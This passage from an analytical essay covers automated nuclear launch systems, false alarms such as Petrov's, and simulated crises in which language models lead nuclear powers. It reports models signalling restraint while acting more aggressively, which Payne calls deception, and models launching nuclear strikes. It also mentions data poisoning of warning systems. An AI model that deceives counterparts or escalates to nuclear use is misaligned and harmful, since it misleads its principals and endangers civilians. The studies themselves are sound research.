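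NATO could try to commit itself first by automating its own defence of Estonia. If Russia believed it had done so, Russia might not invade. But each side would then have a reason to commit itself before the other, and if both did so without the other knowing, an invasion could set off both systems.

An automated threat may also be useful without a clear trigger. Horowitz and colleagues describe a state that faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces and automates more of its command system so that nobody is sure what would cause a launch. The enemy might then limit its attack to avoid triggering one. This is close to pure brinkmanship, though they considered it less likely than automation by a state worried about its second-strike capability.

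### When the two sides understand deterrence differently

Even the apparently clear line in the Estonia scenario could be misapplied. If NATO moved strike aircraft to Poland to reassure the Polish government, Russian software might classify this as the deployment that Putin had forbidden. A Russian officer could make the same mistake, but might check with someone before acting on it.

Russia and NATO may not agree on what deterrence is. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) explains that the Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "holding back" than to deterrence in the Western sense. Western writers usually mean a threat to respond if the other side acts, while the Russian idea also covers preventive action. Russia might therefore raise its forces' alert level to hold NATO back, and NATO might mistake this for preparation for an attack.

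Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. That aim is poorly suited to a machine whose threat depends on everyone knowing what will trigger it. Russia might prefer to announce the machine and keep its trigger vague, which would frighten NATO but give it less information about what to avoid.

Russian strategists have also long been interested in "reflexive control", shaping an opponent's picture of the situation so that the opponent freely chooses what Russia wants. A NATO analyst who knew this might dismiss a true announcement about automated launch as a trick, or might believe a false one if unaware of the practice. Zatsepina fears that AI systems built on one side's assumptions would make such misreadings more likely. The argument is based on doctrine and official statements rather than cases in which an AI system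 misread a signal, so it doesn't show how common the problem would be.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and its leaders wanted the system partly to calm themselves, which shows how far such assumptions can diverge. Horowitz and colleagues infer that a state may misjudge the risks a rival will take. A NATO government that thought no leader would hand a launch decision to a computer could ignore a true warning and send its aircraft anyway.

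## Whether human judgement prevents mistaken launches

A machine that can launch on its own would launch after a false alarm unless its designers had foreseen the fault that caused the alarm. People have had to judge several such alarms since the 1950s, and none has led to a launch. The best known reached Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, in 1983.

### The night of 26 September 1983

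Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Earlier that month, on 1 September, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders also feared that the United States was planning a surprise attack.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen flashed "launch". The computer reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more, and it gave the warning its highest confidence level. Petrov was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, he reported a malfunction instead.

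Petrov later gave several reasons for reporting the warning as a false alarm. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him. He did not fully trust the satellite system, and the warning had passed through 30 layers of checks suspiciously quickly. Ground radar had found nothing, though it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and so could not have confirmed a launch at first. He was never certain, and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

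No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and that the computer had classified it as missile launches. Engineers corrected the problem by checking the data against readings from a satellite in a different orbit.

The number of missiles was probably Petrov's best clue. Suppose an officer initially thinks a real attack and a fault are equally likely. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, but half of all faults would show five missiles, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 2 percent. A programmer could write a rule that does the same calculation, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of the rule could start a war with five missiles aimed at the leadership.

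### What would have happened if he had reported an attack?

Petrov's job was to report warnings, and the Soviet leadership would have decided how to respond. He had no launch button, although popular accounts sometimes suggest that he refused to press one. Accounts also differ on whether he told his superiors anything at all, but the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body, says he called army headquarters to report a malfunction. It describes human judgement that night as "the margin between a computer error and a nuclear exchange".

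That last claim is disputed. Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated, because people throughout the system expected an attack and the system was prone to mistakes. Pavel Podvig points out that at least three levels of assessment and decision were above Petrov's command centre. He also believes the Soviet Union would have launched only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a single source of warning could never have led to a launch, but Russia had an obvious interest in saying so.

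Podvig's account implies that Soviet procedure would have prevented a war even if Petrov had reported an attack, which supports the institutional view, while Blair's implies that a great deal depended on one officer. Podvig's account is more specific about how the system worked, and it suggests that war was much less likely than in the popular story. Still, Petrov kept a false report of an attack from reaching frightened leaders who had little time to check it, which probably reduced the risk of war, though nobody can say by how much.

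Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. He thought they gave him no reward because the fault had embarrassed the scientists responsible for the system. In Scott Sagan's view, this kind of incentive keeps military organisations from learning from their accidents.

### Orlando's case for disobedience

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, 2026) that people have saved the world by departing from their instructions. He draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which depend on people. He thinks doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a decision-maker.

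Besides the Petrov case, Orlando discusses a false alarm on 5 October 1960. A new radar at Thule, Greenland, warned the North American air defence command of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar's signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway. The station explained the mistake before the command had informed the president, so the incident was probably further from war than the 99.9 percent suggests. Still, it shows that a computer can assign near certainty to a false alarm if it has not been programmed to account for echoes from the Moon.

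The two-move game supports Orlando. Launching gives the defender a payoff of −110 instead of −100 after a real attack, and −110 instead of 0 after a false alarm. Launching leaves the defender worse off in both cases, so an officer who hesitates is right, at least once the warning has come. This loss makes nuclear threats hard to believe, but it is also a reason to want someone who can refuse to carry them out.

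Keeping such a person need not weaken deterrence much. Suppose an officer would refuse to act on 90 percent of false alarms but would also wrongly dismiss 40 percent of real attacks. Mistaken launches would be a tenth as frequent, and the chance of retaliation would still be 60 percent, far above the 9 percent that deters the attacker in the game. This is the strongest argument for keeping a person who can refuse, and it holds even if that person's judgement is fairly poor. It is weaker for a state whose chance of retaliating is already close to the threshold.

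However, Orlando also argues that the possibility of automation strengthens deterrence. Because nobody can guarantee that a rival has not automated its weapons, an attacker may fear a response free of conscience or hesitation. But if suspicion is enough to deter, a state can benefit from it without automating its weapons.

### What a machine would not know

A machine-learning system has no examples of a nuclear first strike to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues consider this an especially serious problem for a system meant to predict a surprise attack. A state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch because it fears being struck. Its leaders may also still be undecided, and then there would be no decision for a sensor to detect. A trained system could at best report unusual activity.

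Fixed rules, by contrast, can fail in situations nobody foresaw. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line.

A fixed rule at least gives the same result each time, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes, whereas the reasons for a neural network's decision are hard to trace. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning finds correlations and cannot by itself establish causes. People can recognise a bad answer only if they can check it, and the definitive check on a missile warning may be whether warheads land half an hour later. Today's language models can write plausible explanations of their answers, but these may not describe how the model reached them.

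Some of Orlando's evidence on this point is dated. Orlando cites the failure of GPT-4, a 2023 model, to explain its thinking, and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, many of which newer models can solve. The lack of data on nuclear attacks is a more lasting problem, because better models do not supply that data.

An enemy could also deceive the machine. Horowitz and colleagues describe false inputs that make a neural network misidentify what it sees with high confidence, and "data poisoning", in which someone tampers with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. They knew of no full solution in 2019, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* still says that making systems robust against such attacks has historically been very difficult. An attacker could use these methods to hide a real strike, or a third party that wanted two states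 to fight could use them to fake one.

The speed of AI could make mistaken launches less likely or more likely. Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) sets out the hopeful argument that faster early warning would give leaders more time, which generally improves decisions. If analysing a warning takes eight of the fifteen minutes available and AI cuts this to one, the president gains seven minutes. But military planners might use those minutes to prepare a faster launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for judgement, with commanders under pressure choosing from menus of algorithm-generated options.

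### How well people supervise machines

Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases people had the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". People's tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants is called automation bias.

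Horowitz and colleagues also cite flight-simulator experiments in which participants tended to make more mistakes when they had very good but imperfect automated help. They missed problems that the system did not flag, and they followed the system even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

People sometimes trust machines too little. In other experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm outperform human forecasters still preferred the humans, and they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. An officer whose system had worked well for twenty years might not have had that doubt, so a more reliable machine could make its supervisor less likely to catch an error. Michael Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that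 automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. However, nobody can gain experience with real nuclear attacks, and exercises are only a partial substitute.

If automation bias cut the share of false alarms that the officer refuses to act on from 90 percent to 20 percent, the officer would prevent only a fifth of mistaken launches, though the state could still say that a human was in the loop.

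Lin also argues that if AI processes all the satellite and radar data and sends the president a single confident recommendation, the president formally decides but has nothing else to base the decision on. A Nuclear Threat Initiative report (NTI, 2025), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, arose from the same concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

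In the Soviet Union, the KGB intelligence service ran a computer program called VRYAN that tracked the balance of power and was meant to show leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched what the leaders already feared, and the program's assessments, which were based on these reports, reinforced those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust numbers. The people supervising the program could not correct its errors because they held the same mistaken beliefs.

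AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would blindly follow a machine's advice on the most important decision of their life. This is a good reply to stories in which a president simply obeys, but it is less convincing against Lin's example, in which a president who thinks hard and independently can still only consider what the system has provided. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, expects flexible leaders who think in probabilities and rigid ones who rely on doctrine to differ in how they trust, question or override the same advice. If so, a safeguard that depends on the president's scepticism will be stronger under some presidents than under others.

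Better-designed displays would help officers judge warnings. Petrov's screen displayed a conclusion, "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that it could instead have displayed the satellite's measurement, a flash. The officer would then have had to interpret the flash himself, which takes longer but makes it clear that interpretation is needed.

Lin also proposes criteria for judging whether a use of AI is relatively safe. A use is safer if mistakes do little harm, civilian companies already do something similar, people have time to review the results, and there is a clear right answer to compare them with. It is also safer if the wider system can work without the AI, and if something independent can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these criteria, while deciding within minutes whether a missile attack is under way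 meets almost none.

### The case that people are overrated

One of the best arguments against relying on people comes from Petrov himself, whose account suggests that the safeguard worked only because the right officer happened to be on duty. He believed his civilian training had helped him, and that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have followed their instructions and reported an attack. Armed forces train their members to carry out orders under extreme pressure, and nuclear forces take special care to do so.

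People under pressure may panic, misread the evidence or launch by mistake. Human error also causes some false alarms, as it did in November 1979, when a training tape that simulated an attack ended up in a working American command computer.

Human error is partly why the United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as heavy drinking, debt and mental illness. Lin thinks AI could help by searching the large amounts of information involved and flagging concerns for people to review. This would use AI to improve human judgement without giving AI any part in a launch decision.

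The historical record may also make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because a nuclear war started over a false alarm would have left far fewer people to study it. George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, an Austrian disarmament official quoted by Inter Press Service, said of the close calls that "luck is not a security strategy". If people had an 80 percent chance of deciding correctly in each of five alarms where a mistake would have meant war, they would still have avoided war about a third of the time. An unbroken record is therefore compatible with a fairly high error rate.

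The record also cannot show whether the people who doubted false warnings would recognise a true one, because every alarm so far has been false. Every refusal to launch has therefore been correct, but an officer who ignored every warning since 1945, or a machine that never launched, would have been right each time too. Petrov himself estimated that there was an even chance he was dismissing a real attack.

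### How many mistaken launches would be acceptable?

Suppose automation reduces the yearly chance of an attack by *a* and adds *m* to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. If both disasters would cost the same, automation helps only if

*m* < *a*.

If the machine reduced the yearly chance of attack from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, *a* would be 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. The machine would then be worth using only if it caused no more than one extra mistaken launch every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch would be twice as bad as the attack the machine prevents, perhaps because the attack would have been limited, the limit would be one every 4,000 years. If deterrence was already strong enough without the machine, *a* is zero and no extra risk is worth taking.

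Nobody could show in advance that a machine met this standard. To be 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one mistaken launch in 2,000 years, engineers would have to observe about 6,000 years of operation without one. They could simulate alarms much faster, but only the kinds they had thought of. A rival might also respond by automating its own weapons, and mistaken launches by those weapons would add to the risk.

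However, *m* is the *added* risk, so it also depends on how often people would launch by mistake. If people would do so once in 1,000 years and a machine once in 1,500, *m* is negative, and automation makes mistaken launches rarer. Nobody knows the human rate either. But people already make launch decisions, and nobody has a tested alternative, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to replace them. Robert Peters of the conservative Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to use AI to study how wars escalate, but he judges in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

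Governments may still answer the question differently, because they fear different mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worried most about a false warning of an attack, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real one.

### Requiring several signals to agree

A state can reduce false alarms without AI by requiring different kinds of sensor to report the same attack. Suppose the satellites give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and so does the ground radar. If the faults are independent, both will give one on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. With a third such sensor, all three would give a false alarm on the same day 1,000 times less often than that.

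Requiring sensors to agree makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed, because each sensor misses some. If each detects 95 percent of real attacks, two will both detect about 90 percent of them, and three will all detect about 86 percent. Waiting for radar also takes time, and an enemy could prevent agreement by destroying one sensor. In this example, though, requiring agreement greatly improves safety while missing few additional attacks.

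As with Perimeter's two checks, a shared fault can undo most of that gain. If a single cause makes every sensor give a false warning on one day in 10,000, the state will get a convincing false alarm about every 27 years, no matter how many sensors it adds. The 1979 training tape was a fault of this kind. A realistic training tape contains all the data that a real attack would produce, so the signals all agree. Lin argues that an AI system built to combine them would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real.

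To catch such an error, somebody has to check information from outside the data. An officer could telephone a radar station and ask what its screens show, or ask whether anyone is running an exercise. Engineers could also give a machine a separate connection to the radar station, if they had foreseen the need. A person therefore adds the most protection when they have sources of information that the machine lacks. An officer who sees only the machine's summary is misled by the same faults, and so is hardly a separate check.

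### Acting on a warning or waiting for an explosion

How much these judgements matter depends largely on when a state plans to retaliate. Under launch on warning, it fires when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they can destroy its own. It can instead wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory.

| | Launch on warning | Launch only after detonations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Satellite and radar reports | Nuclear explosions on home soil |
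| Time to decide | Minutes | Potentially hours or days, if weapons and command survive |
| Possible causes of a mistaken launch | Reflected sunlight, the Moon, a training tape, hacked data | An accidental explosion, a terrorist bomb, an attack blamed on the wrong country |
| What the state gives up | Time to check the warning | Weapons and leaders lost in the first strike |

None of the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983 involved an explosion, so none would have met the second condition. Perimeter also required signs of an explosion, which sunlight on clouds could not have produced, so in this respect the semi-automated system was safer than a policy of having people decide within minutes from satellite data. The evidence required before a launch may matter more than whether a machine carries it out.

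A state loses little by waiting if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and even one missile submarine could do terrible damage after every silo was lost. Lin notes that a state that gave up its silo-based missiles would no longer need to launch them on warning, though he does not say whether the United States should give them up.

Waiting is riskier for a smaller power with 100 missiles in silos that its enemy has located. If it could fire 90 of them on warning but only two would survive an attack, a policy of waiting might invite one. Moving some of the missiles to submarines or mobile launchers would let its officers wait for better evidence, so they would not need to be as perceptive as Petrov.

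## How AI models behave when they make the decisions

Perimeter's sensors followed rules that engineers had written. A large language model in the same role would have to interpret the enemy's actions and choose a response, much as a leader would. No government has publicly given a model that role, so the evidence comes from simulated crises.

### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

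The two countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious president. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a premier whom the instructions describe as unpredictable. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for mineral deposits and a plot to overthrow the government. Four of them have a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others can run for 40.

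Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options based on Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder" of 1965:

- eight concessions, up to complete surrender
- a return to the starting positions
- eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure
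- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's cities

Payne gave each rung a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first tactical strike at 450. He gave the models only written descriptions of the rungs, not the values. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raised them by one to three rungs. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

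### Three temperaments

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached the tactical rung or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |

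Claude escalated steadily and often threatened cities but never attacked them. Payne considers it a skilled deceiver. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious actions went beyond what it had announced. Some of this pattern may come from the scoring, because Payne counts an action as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. In a conventional war, an action can be several rungs above the signal and still match. Higher up, a single rung is usually worth 100 points or more, so any player would look less honest there. Still, Claude's serious actions hardly ever fell short of its signals, so its tendency to exceed them does not look accidental.

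It is also unclear whether the signals could have deceived anyone. Payne calls them a way to communicate within a turn, but in the detailed description of the game, each side sees the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the action taken. If so, a false signal could damage the sender's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about that action.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. It usually announced restraint and then showed it. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" more often than either rival's, but they were trusting it to hold back, so they escalated. It lost every such game against another model, despite having the larger share of nuclear power. It also issued 241 explicit conditional threats over the tournament, compared with Claude's 34. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude's side used nuclear weapons, but itself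 only announced that it was considering them. On the same turn, Claude chose a tactical nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. It was behind on the last turn of the race for minerals, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical strike and won. In another game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a series of tactical strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 won all three of its games against Claude that had a deadline, after losing all three that did not. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

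Gemini's signals matched its actions half the time, and it described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Some of this probably came from the instructions, which gave Beta's leader an unpredictable personality. But each model played both leaders in different games, and the models still differed from one another.

The models also misjudged one another in ways much like those Robert Jervis described. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next moves by 43 points, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy.

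### Did nuclear threats work?

Payne found 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable follow-up. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those at the tactical threshold or above. An appendix gives a lower figure for the tactical threshold, 14 percent (4 of 28 cases). Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of 285 explicit conditional threats, about the same rate as for nuclear actions in general.

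Every game began with an aggressor already pressing its rival, so a nuclear threat had to make somebody back down, which is compellence rather than deterrence. The 25 percent figure therefore does not show that nuclear deterrence fails three times out of four. It should also be compared with the rate for conventional moves. If opponents stepped down after only 10 percent of those, nuclear threats would have been fairly effective.

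The game also leaves out the second strike. It ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that launches alone gains territory and can win, even though both countries have missiles on submarines. The games therefore cannot show whether the prospect of retaliation would have stopped a model from launching.

### What the rules and instructions encouraged

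None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest action was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 percent of their choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the side on the higher rung always gained territory, so a concession could only help the other side. The game also rewarded whichever side first used a nuclear weapon, because until then a threat against cities gained no more than a lesser nuclear threat.

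The instructions pushed in the same direction. One scenario told each model that its opponent was about to attack and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Under the brinkmanship formula, a leader for whom conceding is as bad as nuclear war should accept any risk of war short of certainty. A model that launched in this scenario may simply have believed the instructions. The models still responded differently. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4, while Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence, opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

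The training data may also have affected the models' behavior. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that this data contains a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less about ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

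*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the accident rule, under which accidents could only make an action more extreme. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those cases and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Both choices were already drastic, but Payne still cites the results as evidence that the model was willing to wage all-out war.

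News reports emphasized the finding that 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use. Payne's count includes every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and some of those are threats in which no one fires a weapon. Games also averaged about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching that level, about 96 percent of games would reach it at least once. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model reached it in no more than 11 percent of its actions.

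### Other models and human players

Earlier experiments had found that language models escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated conflicts. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most turned to violent or nuclear escalation in rare cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models.

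Few studies compare AI models directly with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, had national security experts and players simulated by AI models play the same Taiwan crisis in separate games. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them considerably. The game had no nuclear options. The paper also describes an earlier attempt by the American military in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more nuclear use.

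*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found much less nuclear use than Payne did. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them crises, and collected some 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models had to advise a real nuclear-armed state and could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

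A 2 percent rate of nuclear use per choice is less reassuring in a long crisis, because over 31 independent choices it would lead to nuclear use at least once about 47 percent of the time. In the benchmark, though, each answer was separate, and no opponent responded to it.

In the same study, Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some states really do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. They had no human answers to compare with, so the study does not show whether experts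 would have been more consistent.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country in a board game that removed nearly every reason for restraint. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching won the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The models were told that the leadership expected to win, and their instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition. When asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs in which its side was losing and in none of the others.

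Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions varied more. With its side already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The language of its reasoning seemed to matter most. Given an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

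GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. In Payne's games without a deadline it was too passive to win, in the benchmark it nearly always avoided nuclear use, and in Touchent's board game it launched almost every time. It is hard to call it a hawk or a dove without knowing its instructions. Newer versions have already replaced the models in Payne's tournament, as he expected, so any description of a model's behavior goes out of date quickly.

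### Why judgement brings back the questions about leaders

Shaoyuan Wu's machine is supposed only to carry out a decision that leaders have already made. A model that interprets the warning and chooses the reply does more than that, so a rival has to judge how much risk the model will accept and whether a threat will make it back down or hit back harder. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Someone who knew only the rules and the weapons could not have predicted either outcome.

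Giving a model discretion also brings back the problem that automation was supposed to solve, because the model may decide, like the defender in the two-move game, that retaliation is pointless. A bereaved president might retaliate anyway out of anger. There is no good reason to count on anger from a model, though it might imitate the vengeful leaders in its training data. Neither Payne's games nor Touchent's test whether a model would retaliate, because one side's launch can end the game before the other responds.

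The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found could even help deterrence. If a model retaliated in only one run out of five, the 20 percent chance of retaliation would still be well above the 9 percent threshold. But the same model might also launch on one doubtful warning out of five. Such a model would pose what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance," because its response would vary from run to run.

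A rival could also study a model in ways that it cannot study a president. If it obtained a copy, it could rehearse the same crisis thousands of times and look for a wording, a deadline or a language that made the model hold back. These rehearsals would be less useful if the rival did not know the model's exact instructions, or if the owner retrained the model, which could happen overnight. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers and rewarded the less aggressive ones, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. If that is right, training shapes a model's restraint roughly as upbringing shapes a leader's, although a company can repeat the training.

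### Do theories about people apply to machines?

James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, written around 2020, argued that classical deterrence theories depend on human perception and rationality and no longer apply once machines take part in decisions. Machines may lack a theory of mind, meaning the ability to work out what others believe and intend. If an opponent showed resolve while also looking for a way out, a program built to seize advantages could miss that the opponent wanted a way out. Johnson cited an experimental RAND wargame, which tentatively found that humans understood such signals better, especially signals of de-escalation, and took more time to find a way out. If machines faced only other machines, he thought, the existing theory would be "effectively redundant". Zatsepina similarly argues that the speed, opacity and biases of AI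 undermine the assumption that the threat of mutual destruction makes rational actors cautious.

The claim about theory of mind has not held up well for language models. Payne's models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and predicted their next moves with some success. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time. The test is generous, because a forecast of 50 would count as correct for any conventional move, but the models clearly had some idea of what the other side was thinking.

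Johnson's practical worry has held up better. Claude and Gemini treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness or bluff, and pressed harder. This shows that models can talk fluently about signals and still misread them. People also misread restraint in this way, so the result does not show that machines need a separate theory.

Payne finds a good deal of support for the theories of Schelling, Kahn and Jervis in the models' reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the models were probably trained on these theorists' work and may be repeating its language, such as the talk of commitment and resolve in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*.

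Backward induction and the retaliation threshold apply to any player, human or not, that consistently prefers some outcomes to others. Arguments about revenge, or about a leader's fear of losing office, depend on facts about people, and researchers would have to test them again on each model. Johnson goes too far in dismissing both kinds of theory. But a model that gives different answers to the same question does not have very consistent preferences, so even the first kind is less reliable than it looks.

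### Simulation without delegation

Panda and Reddie think treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study human judgement and a game with no humans produces data about language models. AI Frontiers objects that the studies matter only if a leader asks an AI about a nuclear strike or has already given it the decision, and considers both extremely unlikely.

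These are good reasons not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but weaker reasons not to run such games. Jensen and colleagues, who oppose letting models make nuclear decisions, note that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who make them. If a model recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of crises, it is useful to know that before relying on its advice.

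Simulations can also test the logic of a theory with few resources. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planners can run far more games with models than with people alone. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The experimenters varied the number of players, whether the players knew when the game would end, and whether they could talk. The main effects appeared within each model, even though some models were much more belligerent than others from the start. Researchers who compare the same model's choices under different conditions do not have to assume that it behaves like a person.

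The same method could fill the gap in Payne's and Touchent's games. A researcher could rerun Touchent's board game, changing only the other side's chance of retaliating to 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent, and see whether the models launched less often as the chance rose. If GPT-5.2 stopped launching at 20 percent, its behaviour in the original game would look like a response to the lack of any deterrent. If it kept launching, that would be a strong reason to keep it away from anything to do with nuclear weapons. Researchers would still need to compare either result with the behaviour of human players before applying it to human leaders.

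Panda and Reddie see more value in models as assistants in games that people play. A model could write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' actions differed from their stated reasons. Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* contrasts AI-generated pictures of an adversary's intentions with traditional wargaming, which disciplines the imagination by making people work through uncertainty. A fluent AI forecast might let officials skip that work. Panda and Reddie also want nuclear strategists to write more about how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because future models will read it.

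## What governments have promised about human control

No government says it wants a machine to decide when to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea.

### The wording

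| Who | When | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
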